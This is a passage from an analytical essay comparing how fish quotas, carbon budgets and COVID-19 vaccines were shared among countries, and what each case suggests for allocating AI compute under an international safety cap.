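Ministers had named three criteria in 1980 without giving them weights, and the European Commission turned them into a formula. The formula started with each country's average catch in 1973–78, leaving out excess by-catch from industrial fishing and edible fish caught to be ground into meal and oil. It then added an allowance for places that depended heavily on fishing. Ireland, for instance, was to double its 1975 catch by 1978, because its fleet was underdeveloped and shares based on past catches alone would have been unfavourable to it (Scholaert, 2026, *Impact of Brexit on EU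 fishing quotas*).

The remaining criterion compensated countries for lost fishing grounds. In the 1970s coastal states around the Atlantic extended their fishing zones to 200 miles and shut foreign boats out. For each stock, the Commission took a country's average share of the catch in 1973–76, multiplied it by the total allowable catch, and subtracted what the country could still lawfully take. It stopped at 1976 because that was the last year before the general extension (European Commission, 1980).

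The best-known regime based on past use adjusted the record of past use in two ways before using it to set shares. Ministers agreed in 1976 on the principle of special treatment for Ireland and northern Britain, known as the Hague preferences, but the first full allocation took seven more years. According to Sobrino and Sobrido, the preferences came from bargaining, not from any objective study of need.

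In 2020 the preferences cut France's share of saithe west of Scotland from the 72.57 per cent set by its key to 47.40 per cent, and raised Britain's from 17.69 to 42.37 per cent. But they are not legally binding, and Ireland has to ask for them each year. For 2026 the other members refused, even though the mackerel stock was at a historic low and the preferences exist to guarantee a minimum when catches are small.

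The keys have barely changed in over forty years, and much of the burden has fallen on newcomers. Spain had a fleet nearly three-quarters the size of the whole Community's when it applied to join, and most existing members wanted a system in place before negotiations began. The European Court of Justice later noted that the formula did not change when Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, and that it excluded both of them. Spain sued, and in *Spain v Council* (1992) the court held that each country keeps its fixed percentage until the Council amends the rules, and that the Council has no general duty to redistribute.

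Spain accepted these terms because membership brought it much besides fish. Places that cared more about fish chose differently. The Faroe Islands stayed out because of fishing when Denmark joined in 1973. In August 2026 Icelanders voted by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent against resuming accession talks (Liboreiro, 2026, *Iceland says 'No'*). *Iceland Rejects Reopening EU Accession Talks* (All Things Nordic, 2026) attributes the result to fishing and sovereignty.

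Britain found that leaving the EU was the quickest way for a member to get a large change in its quota shares. The post-Brexit trade agreement moved fishing rights worth about a quarter of the EU's catch in British waters to the United Kingdom over five years. Britain's share of North Sea sole rose from 4.28 to 17 per cent. But Britain also lost its Hague preferences, so its real gain for some stocks was much smaller than the headline figure.

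### The new-member problem

Outside the EU, no court upholds the allocation keys. Regional fishing bodies manage stocks that cross between national waters and the high seas, where any state may fish. Suppose the members of such a body have cut their catches for ten years to rebuild a stock, and have divided the whole catch by history. A new country then asks to join. It has no history, so it would get no quota under this rule, and it can do better by staying out and fishing anyway. If the members offer it a generous quota, their own quotas shrink and more countries will apply. Members who foresee this have less reason to rebuild the stock.

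Article 8 of the 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement lets states with a "real interest" in a fishery join the body that manages it, and only states that join or agree to apply its rules may fish there. Article 17 requires countries that stay outside the body to cooperate as well, and lets members act against boats that undermine the rules. These provisions considerably restrict the old freedom to fish the high seas, but they bind only countries that have accepted the agreement.

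Under Article 11, members deciding what a newcomer gets must consider the state of the stock, the fishing patterns of new and existing members, what each has contributed to conservation and research, the needs of coastal communities and countries that depend on fishing, and the interests of developing states in the region. Past use is on the list, but the article gives the factors no weights. Europe's ministers set no weights in 1980 either, but a commission then had the job of writing a formula, and no commission had that job for Article 11.

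Incumbents have tended to interpret the list in their own favour. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) resolved in 1999 that its stocks were fully allocated and that new members should expect little beyond fisheries not yet allocated. Other bodies have been unable to agree on shares even among existing members. The Atlantic tuna commission failed again in November 2026 to divide yellowfin tuna. *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* (Bylett 2026) reports that boats have exceeded the overall limit for the past 12 years.

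### Canada, Spain and the Greenland halibut

While the UN talks were still under way, Canada and Spain came close to a naval confrontation over Greenland halibut. Around 1990 Spanish trawlers that had lost access to grounds off southern Africa had begun catching the fish just beyond Canada's 200-mile zone. NAFO set the first overall limit for these waters at 27,000 tonnes for 1995, roughly half the recent catch. In February 1995 its members narrowly voted to give Canada 16,300 tonnes, about 60 per cent, and the European Union 3,400, under 13 per cent.

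The EU based its claim on the most recent years, when Spanish boats had dominated the fishery beyond Canada's zone, while Canada cited a longer period and its position as the coastal state. NAFO's rules let a member opt out of a decision by objecting to it. The EU did so and set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes, or 69 per cent of the total catch limit.

On 9 March 1995 Canadian officers fired warning shots, boarded the Spanish trawler *Estai* in international waters and took it to Newfoundland. Spain sent a patrol ship. A settlement in April cut Canada's quota for the year to 10,000 tonnes, allowed European boats about 5,000 tonnes beyond what they had already caught, and required an observer on every vessel. Spain took the seizure to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 1998 that it had no jurisdiction because Canada had excluded such disputes in advance.

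The deal was not clearly a win for any principle. Europe was free to reject the share NAFO had voted to give it, and force moved the parties to a share both could accept. The observers may have been the most useful part of the deal, because neither side had trusted the other's figures.

### Mackerel: agreement on the total, none on the shares

A longer dispute arose when the resource itself moved. From about 2006, north-east Atlantic mackerel spread north-west into the waters of Iceland and Greenland. Iceland's catch rose from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 159,263 in 2011, or 17 per cent of the total. The Faroe Islands, which had a small historical share, increased their catch from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011. Countries with a long record in the fishery saw this as an invasion of their stock, but Iceland was fishing in its own waters, where it had a right to fish.

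With no agreed division, each government declared its own quota. The figures that ICES compiled show how the declarations added up.

| Year | Advised catch (tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas (tonnes) | Quotas above advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | up to 572,000 | 885,000 | 55% |
| 2014 | up to 1,011,000 | 1,392,000 | 38% |
| 2018 | 550,948 | 998,000 | 81% |
| 2023 | 782,066 | 1,188,265 | 52% |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 760,714 | 32% |

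Mackerel catches have exceeded the scientific advice by 39 per cent on average since 2010. The European Commission's *The management of mackerel in the North-East Atlantic for 2023* (2022) records that all six coastal parties accepted the advised figure of 782,066 tonnes as the right total catch for 2023. They then declared quotas that together exceeded it by half.

A 2014 agreement between the EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands set aside 15.6 per cent of the total mackerel quota for countries that might sign later. But in 2015 Iceland, Greenland and Russia, the three that had stayed out, landed 27 per cent of all the mackerel caught. Joining would have required them to cut their catch steeply, and they faced no penalty for staying out.

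That agreement collapsed after Brexit. Britain, Norway and the Faroe Islands made their own in 2024, and the EU rejected it because what remained did not reflect historical shares. In December 2025 Iceland signed a mackerel-sharing deal for the first time, with a share of 12.5 per cent. The deal, reproduced in the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks*, gives its four signatories 79.45 per cent between them. Russia's self-declared quota stood at 22.5 per cent in June 2026, according to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026). Together these claims come to about 102 per cent, not counting the EU or Greenland.

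The four also set the total for 2026 at 299,010 tonnes, 72 per cent above the advice. ICES had assessed this total among its scenarios and found a 57 per cent chance that it would leave the stock below its critical limit in 2027, against 50 per cent for the advised catch. The EU at first kept to the advice. When no wider deal followed, it adopted the higher total, and so did Greenland. Restraint usually fails this way, because a party that holds back alone mostly leaves fish for the others.

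Europêche's *Four-party mackerel agreement sidelines EU, rewards overfishing and creates unlevel playing field* (2025) states the European industry's complaint in its title, and the complaint has some merit. Iceland built up a catch record by fishing without an agreement, and the other parties recognised that record after nearly twenty years. Yet a division based purely on old catches would have denied Iceland almost any share of the mackerel that now feed in its own waters, which seems no fairer. Countries whose waters the fish had left would also have resisted shares based on where the fish live.

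Recent news is somewhat better. The other members of the regional fisheries commission capped Russia's catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes from August 2026 and barred their own vessels from refuelling Russian boats that exceed it. Norway's marine research institute expected a total catch of about 400,000 tonnes for the year, more than twice the advised amount but about half the previous year's catch (Havforskningsinstituttet, *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027*, 2026). The spawning stock has edged back above its limit, and the advised catch for 2027 is 352,938 tonnes.

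### The Nauru Agreement: selling access

The eight Pacific island states in the Nauru Agreement of 1982, including Kiribati, Papua New Guinea and Tuvalu, profited from a valuable fishery that they had hardly fished themselves. Their combined waters hold much of the world's skipjack tuna, but fleets from Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States long took most of the catch and paid modest fees. Shares based on past use would have given those fleets the fishery permanently.

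In 2007 the group began to limit the days that large net-fishing vessels could spend in its waters, and to sell those days. Each member gets an allotment, which it can sell to foreign fleets or trade with other members. All members observe a minimum price, which reached $8,000 a day in the mid-2010s. The group's income from access rose from about $60 million in 2010 to about $500 million a year by the end of the decade.

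International law gave each state control over its own 200-mile zone, so fleets had to pay to fish there. The members also refused to undercut one another and required vessels that bought fishing days to stay out of pockets of high seas between their zones. An island selling alone would have had little leverage, because both the tuna and the boats could move to neighboring zones.

### What carries over to compute

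Late starters have a much stronger complaint about past-use shares for compute than for fish, because compute grows so fast. Suppose two countries' compute grows 2.5-fold a year along the same path, but one started three years later. On any given date the late starter holds about 6 per cent as much as the other, and past-use shares would make that ratio permanent. Iceland went from nothing to a sixth of the mackerel catch in six years because no rule stopped it, but a compute budget would prevent a latecomer from expanding its share in this way.

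Some latecomers are also late because other governments blocked chip sales to them. Those governments can lift their export controls, but shares based on past use would turn the resulting advantage into a treaty right. When the Commission set Europe's keys, it credited members for fish they could no longer catch because foreign governments had closed their waters. A compute formula could similarly credit countries for chips they were barred from buying. Estimating how many chips they would have bought would be much harder than reading old catch records, and China and the United States would disagree about the answer.

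If governments expect a cap based on past use, each has a reason to buy as many chips as it can before the count, which would speed up the build-up that a safety cap is supposed to restrain. To prevent this, negotiators could pick a date that has already passed. The choice of date would noticeably change the allocations, since the share of the five largest American owners rose by eight percentage points in less than two years. As with the halibut, each side would prefer a particular year.

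Basing compute shares on past use has one advantage that it lacks in fishing. It adds no new holders, and there is a safety case for having few holders if a single large training run could do all the harm. But it also leaves the largest allowances with the countries best able to carry out such a run, so the danger from a single run is at least as good a reason for tight limits on everyone's runs as for unequal budgets.

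Most excluded countries would be less able to break a cap like this than Iceland was, because mackerel swam into Icelandic waters, whereas chips arrive only if someone sells them. A cap based on past use might therefore last for some time against poor countries that thought it unjust. The greater risk comes from excluded countries that have money, electricity and engineers, and could turn to a rival chip supplier. They would have the same reason to stay out that Iceland had in 2015, when it was offered a share well below what it could catch on its own.

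The Pacific approach would suit countries that control something frontier developers cannot easily replace, such as the Dutch machines or the Taiwanese factories. It would be less useful to a country whose only asset is land for data centres, because companies can build elsewhere unless many such countries agree on terms and keep to them.

Shares based on past use would be more defensible if they were temporary. Owners would keep the chips they have, and members would divide new capacity by some other rule, on a schedule like the five-year transfer of fishing quota after Brexit. If the budget grew, new chips would soon provide more capacity than the old ones, so latecomers would lose fairly little by letting owners keep theirs. If the budget were frozen, there would be no new capacity to divide, and latecomers could gain only if owners had no right to replace worn-out chips.

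## Equal shares, responsibility and ability to pay: emissions budgets

In climate talks, countries that industrialized late have argued for emissions shares based on population, on who caused the problem, and on who can afford to fix it. They needed a more general argument than countries that come late to a fishery, which can often point out that the fish are in their own waters, because nobody owns the air.

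The resource to be shared is a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit before warming passes a chosen limit. Scientists can estimate it because warming rises roughly in line with all the carbon dioxide ever emitted, regardless of who emitted it or when. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the remaining budget for 1.5°C of warming at 150 billion tonnes. The world will emit about 43 billion tonnes this year, and at that rate the budget would last less than four years.

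No treaty has divided the whole carbon budget among countries. The evidence consists of moral arguments, many calculations of what each country would get, and one treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, that set binding emissions limits for some countries.

### Equal shares per person

In *One World* (2002), the philosopher Peter Singer compares the atmosphere to a sink into which everybody pours waste. Nobody needed a rule for sharing it while it seemed bottomless, but now it is nearly blocked. He argues that since no one can show a better claim to the remaining capacity than anyone else, each person should get an equal share. Singer thinks that counting past emissions would be harder on rich countries, and he offers equal shares partly as a compromise simple enough to negotiate. Because a country could gain a larger allocation by increasing its population, he suggests basing allocations on UN population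 forecasts fixed in advance.

Singer later co-authored a paper criticising the equal-shares rule. In *Ethical choices behind quantifications of fair contributions under the Paris Agreement*, Dooley, Holz and colleagues (2021) point out that emissions matter to people only because of what they make possible, such as a warm house or a job. Someone who heats a house with coal through a Mongolian winter needs more of them than someone in Iceland, where the heat is geothermal. If needs differ, equal emissions lead to unequal standards of living.

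The law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach also raise a practical objection in *Climate Change Justice* (2010). The allowances would go to governments, and nothing ensures that a government would spend the proceeds on its poor. The largest transfers would also go to populous countries, which are not always the poorest.

Equal shares would require the United States to cut its emissions by more than two-thirds at once. Aubrey Meyer, a musician who helped found the Global Commons Institute in London, proposed a way to phase them in, called contraction and convergence. Total emissions contract each year, while national shares converge from past use to population. A country's share s in any year is

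s = (1 − w) × past share + w × population share

where w rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the date of convergence.

Suppose the scheme starts in 2030 with a global limit of 38 billion tonnes, about today's fossil emissions, and that the limit falls steadily to 10 billion in 2050, when w reaches 1. The United States has roughly 13 per cent of fossil emissions and 4 per cent of the world's people. In 2040, w is 0.5, and the American share is 0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 4 = 8.5 per cent. With rounded shares for China (32 and 17 per cent) and India (8 and 18 per cent), the allowances in billions of tonnes are:

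| Year | w | Global limit | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0 | 38 | 4.9 | 12.2 | 3.0 |
| 2040 | 0.5 | 24 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| 2050 | 1 | 10 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

India's share more than doubles, but its allowance grows only slightly and then shrinks, because the total falls so fast. Over the twenty years, an American would get about three and a half times as much as an Indian, although the scheme ends with equal shares. The scheme would also allow 480 billion tonnes of emissions, more than three times the remaining budget for 1.5°C. When a budget is shrinking, slow convergence divides most of it according to past use, because shares become equal only when little is left.

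### Counting past emissions

Supporters of historical responsibility want to count what each country has already emitted. Under equal cumulative shares, every country gets the same total emissions per person over a long period, and those that have used more than their share get less from now on.

The philosopher Henry Shue gave the best-known argument for this in 1999. He argued that if one party has gained an advantage by imposing burdens on others without their consent, the others may demand that it bear extra burdens at least as large as the advantage. Simon Caney, who sympathises, pointed out in 2005 that many of the emitters are dead and that many had no reason to think burning coal did any harm. It seems odd to charge a young German for the emissions of a Prussian ironmaster who didn't know they were harmful.

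Shue replies that the objection about ignorance confuses punishment with liability. Someone who unknowingly lets a bath overflow into the flat below does not deserve a fine, but still has to pay for the neighbour's ceiling. The objection about dead emitters is harder to answer. Some reply that living people still benefit from the wealth their ancestors built up. Caney doubts that industrialisation made them better off, since without it those particular people would never have been born. He concludes that those who can best afford it should pay for emissions that no living person can answer for.

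Even if countries were excused for emissions they made before the harm was widely known, they would still have a good deal to account for. The UN's climate science panel published its first report in 1990, and it has since found that 42 per cent of all the carbon dioxide people emitted up to 2019 was emitted from 1990 onward.

The starting date still changes each country's share. The fullest comparison is *Implications of various effort-sharing approaches for national carbon budgets and emission pathways* (van den Berg et al., 2019), which divides a budget of about 1,000 billion tonnes for 2011 to 2100 among countries. It compares three starting dates: 1850, when industrialisation was under way; 1970, when scientists began to publish more about warming; and 1990. Under equal cumulative shares, starting in 1850 instead of 1990 gives China and India 60 billion tonnes more each. The paper also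 discounts old emissions by about 2 per cent a year, because early factories burned more carbon per tonne of steel than new ones need to, and because natural sinks have since absorbed some of the gas. At that rate, a tonne emitted in 1900 counts for about a ninth of a tonne emitted in 2010.

### Ability to pay

The Greenhouse Development Rights framework, which Paul Baer, Tom Athanasiou and two co-authors published in 2008, combines responsibility with ability to pay. It sets an income threshold of about $7,500 a year per person, below which people owe nothing. Income above the threshold counts as capacity, and emissions linked to that income count as responsibility. Each country's share of the world's total on this combined index is its share of the climate effort. The calculation accounts for inequality within countries, so a rich family in Mumbai adds to India's share and a poor family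 in Mississippi adds nothing to America's. This partly answers Posner and Weisbach's complaint that national averages hide differences between individuals.

Unlike the other rules, the framework divides the cuts instead of the budget. Suppose that without climate policy the world would emit 4,000 billion tonnes this century, and that the budget is 1,000 billion. The world must then avoid 3,000 billion tonnes. A country with 30 per cent of the index is responsible for avoiding 900 billion of those. If it would have emitted only 500 billion, its allowance is minus 400 billion, so it would have to stop emitting and pay for 400 billion tonnes of cuts elsewhere.

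A smaller global budget requires larger cuts, which make rich countries' allowances more negative. In the calculations by van den Berg and colleagues, India's allowance exceeded America's by 820 billion tonnes under a global budget of 1,000 billion, and by 925 billion under a budget of 400 billion. Under most other rules, a smaller budget narrowed the gap.

The method's weakness is that it relies on a forecast of what a country would have emitted without a policy. Nobody can observe that amount, and a government that argues successfully for a high forecast gets a larger allowance.

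Ability to pay can also be used alone, without counting past emissions. It then ignores how a country got its money, so a country that grew rich on nuclear power owes as much as one that grew rich on coal. Dooley and colleagues note that ability to pay is only forward-looking, and want negotiators to combine it with a backward-looking principle. China does worst when only income counts, because its income per head is already above the world average and its past emissions, which would have helped its case, are left out.

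### Leaving every state better off

Posner and Weisbach think a climate treaty should not have to do all of this. They accept that rich countries should help poor ones, but say that cash or aid would do this better than emissions allowances. They also deny that whole nations can owe damages for what some of their members once did. They instead propose International Paretianism, the condition that every state must consider itself better off with the treaty than without it.

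If a climate treaty must leave every country better off than it would be with no treaty, a country that expects little damage from warming and would find cuts expensive must be paid to join, even if it is rich. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has called this climate extortion. The requirement also favours whoever does the damage. Bangladesh would be better off with any deal that reduced its flooding a little, so a treaty could give nearly all the gains to other countries and still meet the requirement.

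Posner and Weisbach can answer that a just treaty won't protect anyone, including Bangladesh, if no state signs it. This is their best point, and it limits what negotiators can hope for. But the condition that a treaty leave every state better off is much less convincing as an account of fair division, because many divisions meet it. Their proposal to deal with poverty separately also assumes that somebody will do so.

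The condition also does not ensure that a treaty will last. In Barrett's model, every country can be better off under full cooperation than with no treaty and still gain by leaving while the others keep cooperating.

### How far a budget moves

National budgets depend heavily on the principle chosen. In the calculations by van den Berg and colleagues, the United States gets 160 billion tonnes if shares follow past use, about 30 years of emissions at its rate at the time, but below minus 300 billion under Greenhouse Development Rights. Under equal cumulative shares, the United States and Russia have negative budgets, and the European Union and Japan have budgets near zero. Under Greenhouse Development Rights, China and India together get more than 80 per cent of the world's budget. Results vary much less across principles for Brazil, China and Russia, whose income or emissions per person are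 nearer the world average.

Budgets also depend on how a single principle is applied. Under ability to pay, measuring income at market exchange rates instead of by what it buys locally raises India's budget by 40 billion tonnes and lowers the EU's by 48 billion. *Regional GHG reduction targets based on effort sharing* (Niklas Höhne and others, 2014) compared more than 40 studies and also found that the results often depended largely on how a modeller put a principle into practice. Averaged over all the rules, the older industrial countries would have to emit about half as much in 2030 as in 2010 to meet a strict target, but the range was large.

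Dooley and colleagues examined sixteen influential studies of how to divide emissions among countries. Ten were presented as neutral, explicitly or by implication, usually because they covered many principles and reported the range or the average. But the mix of principles was rarely balanced. Shares based on past emissions appeared most often and most centrally, sometimes in blends that started with them and phased them out, which skewed results in favour of rich countries. The studies often left out need. The Climate Action Tracker, whose ratings of national pledges newspapers often quote, discarded some studies as statistical outliers, and so excluded entire moral positions.

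They object that averaging past use with the protection of the poor is contradictory, because protecting the poor would take away some of the advantages that allocating by past use guarantees. A figure halfway between the two is therefore not a compromise that anyone holds as a principle. They single out the 50–50 blend of population and past use, which its proposers called the most viable option without saying for whom.

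This criticism seems right about the averages but a little unfair to some of the modellers. Van den Berg and colleagues, whose study is among those criticised, openly say that value judgements affect their results. They set their defaults by sending a questionnaire to their own co-authors and taking the most common answer, which is an odd way to decide whether to count past emissions from 1850. Dooley and colleagues also make value judgements, such as excluding past use altogether, and defend them openly, as they ask others to do. Pelz and colleagues (2025) have since listed the stages at which such judgements enter a calculation, from interpreting a principle to choosing how to present the result.

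### Kyoto's binding targets

Governments chose a simpler approach than any of these formulas. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, developed countries accepted binding limits for 2008 to 2012, mostly set as percentages of their 1990 emissions. The EU was to cut by 8 per cent, the United States by 7, and Canada and Japan by 6, while Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 level. Developing countries had no limits.

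The EU, unlike the protocol, then took need into account. *EU burden sharing experiences* (2023) describes how the EU's members divided their joint target according to their circumstances. Luxembourg agreed to cut its emissions by 28 per cent, while Portugal, then much poorer, could increase its emissions by 27 per cent. The members already shared a budget and a court, and expected to bargain with one another for decades.

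Kyoto also allowed countries to trade. A country that emitted less than its limit could sell the difference as permits. Trading separates who makes the cuts from who pays for them. If avoiding a tonne of emissions costs $100 in Japan and $20 in Ukraine, Japan can buy a permit for, say, $50, and Ukraine makes the cut. Both gain, and total emissions stay the same. The number of permits each country received at the start decides only who gets the money. Singer wanted trading alongside equal shares because poor countries would have had a large surplus to sell.

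The surplus went instead to Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours. Their industries had collapsed after 1990 for reasons unrelated to the climate, so they held far more permits than they needed. By the end of 2012 the total surplus, including other countries' permits, was about 13 billion tonnes. Critics called it hot air, since each surplus permit sold let the buyer emit a tonne without anyone else cutting one. Most buyers avoided these permits, and in 2012 governments restricted their use. The baseline caused the problem, because a limit based on one year's use reflects whatever else was happening that year.

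In July 1997, before the Kyoto Protocol was finished, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that bound the United States without also binding developing countries in the same period. President Clinton signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. American senators and Indian negotiators both appealed to fairness, but the senators meant the same obligations for everyone from now on, while the Indians meant obligations that reflected past emissions.

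Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, but its emissions rose. By 2009 they were about 17 per cent above the 1990 level, and in December 2011 the government announced that it would withdraw. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that staying in would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars in permits. Withdrawal took effect in December 2012, about two weeks before the commitment period ended, and Canada paid nothing. Kyoto's penalty for missing a target was a deduction from the next period's allowance, so it had no effect on a country that had withdrawn.

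Japan and Russia declined targets for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that created it came into force on the last day of the period.

### Self-set pledges and the court

With the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries stopped trying to divide an emissions budget. Each now sets its own pledge, renews it every five years and explains why it is fair. Nearly every state joined, including many that would never have accepted a limit set by others. The United States has still left twice, most recently in January 2026.

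Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*, which summarises the UN Environment Programme's 2026 assessment, reports that countries' pledges would deliver at most a third of the emissions cuts needed by 2035. UNRIC's *Climate* (2026), which covers the same assessment, says that warming will inevitably exceed 1.5°C. Letting each country judge its own fair share is a good way to get countries to sign, but each government tends to choose the principle that lets it do the least.

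In a July 2025 advisory opinion for the UN General Assembly, the International Court of Justice (2025) held that a country's discretion over its pledge is limited. Each country must do its utmost, and the pledges taken together must be capable of holding warming to 1.5°C. How much a country is legally required to do depends on its past emissions, level of development and circumstances.

The judges gave historical responsibility less force than Shue's argument would. They held that differentiated responsibility guides the interpretation of existing duties but creates no new ones, and that the polluter-pays principle does not apply directly between states unless a treaty says so. They also held that Kyoto remains in force and that missing a target under it may be an unlawful act, which perhaps makes the timing of Canada's withdrawal look more prudent. The court did not say how to divide the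 collective duty among countries.

Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) calls the opinion non-binding but far from symbolic. UN Geneva's *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling* (2026) reports that the General Assembly endorsed it in May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the eight opposed. One delegate, quoted in IISD's *UN initiates follow up to ICJ opinion on climate change* (2026), objected that the court's approach would interfere with each state's right to manage its own energy policy. Bansard, who leads a team that reports on the negotiations, thought the opinion might push governments to spell out what differentiated responsibility means in practice.

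It had not done so by the end of the year's climate conference, in Antalya in November. The conference ended without its main agreement, which the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected because it lacked clear language on fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Many developing countries were unhappy about money. Das (2026), in *COP31 ends with no major deal*, describes widening rifts over equity and historical responsibility. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the campaign group Third World Network, put most of the blame on the EU and report that governments also could not agree on guidance for what a pledge should contain.

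### Whether frontier states owe a compute debt

Carbon emitted in 1950 uses up part of today's carbon budget, but a chip that trained a model in 2024 does not reduce the room for other chips in 2027. An excluded country might argue that the United States and China, like the early industrialisers, have had their turn, but because of this difference the parallel fails at its most important point.

Early developers did indirectly reduce the amount of compute that a training run can safely use. Better methods keep lowering the compute needed to build a dangerous system, so a later cap must be lower to be equally safe. The leading companies found many of those methods, and they trained their own models before any cap existed. A latecomer would face a stricter limit than the leaders ever did, partly because of the leaders' own research.

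This seems a real ground for complaint, but it is hard to put a figure on. Nobody has recorded who lowered the threshold by how much, and some of the work came from university researchers who published it for everyone. Latecomers have also benefited from the research through free models and cheap services, although they benefited from industrialisation and vaccines too. The catastrophe that a cap is meant to prevent has not happened, so the debt would be for imposing a risk rather than doing damage.

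A climate debt can be repaid with a larger emissions allowance, since a tonne does the same harm whoever emits it. But if latecomers were repaid in compute, they would train above the ceiling until they caught up, adding exactly the runs the cap exists to stop. A compute debt would make more sense as a duty on frontier states to pay for inspection and share what their head start produced.

### A harm to limit or a good to share

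*Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (2024) distinguishes principles such as equality, which usually establish a right to use a resource, from principles such as responsibility and ability to pay, which establish a duty to contribute. In climate talks the two are interchangeable, because a bigger duty to cut emissions is a smaller right to emit, but for compute they are separate questions. Frontier training runs resemble pollution in that one party's run puts everybody at risk, and it is hard to see why anyone should have an equal right to a share of them. Ordinary computing for hospitals, schools and businesses is much more like energy, which people have good reason to want more of.

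Equal shares per person therefore suit the second kind better than the first. Dooley and colleagues' objection still applies, though, because people want what compute can do for them. A country without reliable electricity or engineers would get little from its share of chips, and might prefer good access to someone else's.

Equal shares would also require a larger adjustment than in climate policy. The United States emits about three times its per-head share of carbon dioxide, but has about eighteen times its per-head share of recent compute. Contraction and convergence could soften the change if the compute budget grew, which the carbon budget cannot do. America's share could fall from 72 to 4 per cent without any loss of capacity once the total had grown eighteenfold. That would take a little over three years at the current growth rate, but a budget growing that fast would hardly be a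 safety cap. At 25 per cent a year, it would take about thirteen years. The leading countries would keep their existing capacity but could not add to it while others caught up, and they may dislike that as much as a cut.

Trading compute permits would be safe only with a limit on the size of any single run that buying more permits could not raise. Countries that could not use their shares would sell them, which would earn poor countries some money and move chips to where the power and engineers are. But without that limit, one buyer could acquire enough compute for a dangerous run, however finely the treaty had divided the budget. Unused shares would also bring back the problem of Kyoto's "hot air", or surplus permits. If half the shares went unused, the cap would look strict, but compute use would rise once their owners sold them.

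Under Posner and Weisbach's condition, excluded countries would get almost nothing. A country with a thousand chips had no prospect of reaching a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, so it gives up little and gains some protection. It therefore counts as better off even without a share of the compute, a vote or money. Any payments would go to the frontier states, which give up the most. Only a government that doubted the danger, or had a good chance of building frontier systems itself, could hold out for more.

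If a single large run can do the harm, governments would have to agree on the compute ceiling together, because a hundred strict national limits would give little protection if one country's limit were loose. Self-set pledges brought nearly every country into the Paris Agreement, and because emissions cuts add together, even a third of the necessary cuts prevents some of the warming. For compute, governments could leave to self-set pledges only matters where a shortfall does limited damage, such as how much each rich country pays towards other countries' access.

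## Shares by need: vaccines under COVAX

Equal shares per person treat a country in a disaster the same as one that has escaped it. A principle of need gives most to the people who would suffer most without the resource. The best test of this principle between countries is the sharing of COVID-19 vaccines from 2020 to 2022, when doses were scarce and nearly every government publicly agreed that need should count.

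### Need, priority and sufficiency

People use "need" for at least three ideas. In the strict sense, dividing by need means sending a resource where it prevents the most harm. Priority to the worst off means giving extra weight to people who are already badly off, for instance because they are poor or tend to die young, even if the resource would prevent less harm among them. A sufficiency threshold is a level that counts as enough, which everyone must reach before anyone gets more.

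Suppose a rich country, a poor country and an island country have 10 million people each and share a fund of 2 million vaccine courses, each of which protects one person. The rich country has an elderly population and a severe outbreak, and it has already bought 1 million courses of its own. The poor country has a moderate outbreak, and the island has few cases. Each million courses from the fund would save 5,000 lives in the rich country, 2,000 in the poor one and 500 on the island. Under the threshold, a country has enough when it has courses for 10 per cent of its population.

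| Rule | Rich country (million courses) | Poor country | Island | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Priority (a life in the poor country counts three times) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Sufficiency | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2,500 |
| Equal shares per person | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5,000 |

Allocating by need saves the most lives, but it gives all the courses to the country that could best afford to buy more. Under priority, the result depends on the weight, and at any weight below 2.5 the courses would go to the rich country instead. Allocating by sufficiency saves the fewest lives, because the rich country has already reached the threshold even though its outbreak continues.

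### How COVAX worked

*Expert Views on COVAX and Equitable Global Access to COVID-19 Vaccines* (Manriquez Roa, Holzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that ten countries took 90 per cent of the vaccine in the 2009 influenza pandemic. To prevent a repeat, three organisations set up COVAX in 2020: the World Health Organization (WHO), Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, and CEPI, which funds vaccine development. COVAX pooled its participants' money and orders and bought in advance from several manufacturers. Most vaccine candidates fail, but this arrangement gave each country a claim on whichever ones worked.

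By early 2021, 182 countries had joined COVAX, as Herlitz, Lederman and colleagues (2021) report in *Just allocation of COVID-19 vaccines*. Donors paid for the doses of 92 low- and middle-income countries. The others paid for their own and could ask for enough to cover 10 to 50 per cent of their people. The programme aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

WHO's (2020) allocation rules had two phases. In the first, each country would receive doses in proportion to its population, initially for 3 per cent of its people, a figure based on the highest proportion of health workers in any country. Further instalments would follow until every country had covered 20 per cent, which WHO thought would include most health workers, people over 65 and younger people with dangerous medical conditions. Only then would WHO rank countries by risk, based on how fast the virus was spreading,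 whether influenza was also circulating, how strong the health system was and how full the hospitals were. It left out death rates because countries reported them too inconsistently. *Which countries need COVID-19 vaccines the most?* adds that COVAX reserved up to 5 per cent of doses for groups such as refugees and asylum seekers.

The 20 per cent was a sufficiency threshold set by population, and differences in need counted only after every country had reached it. In a paper attached to the rules, WHO's own ethics advisers had instead recommended ending the pandemic as the first priority and protecting those at greatest risk of serious illness as the second. They listed population shares as one of several options that could reasonably be called fair.

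### The Fair Priority Model

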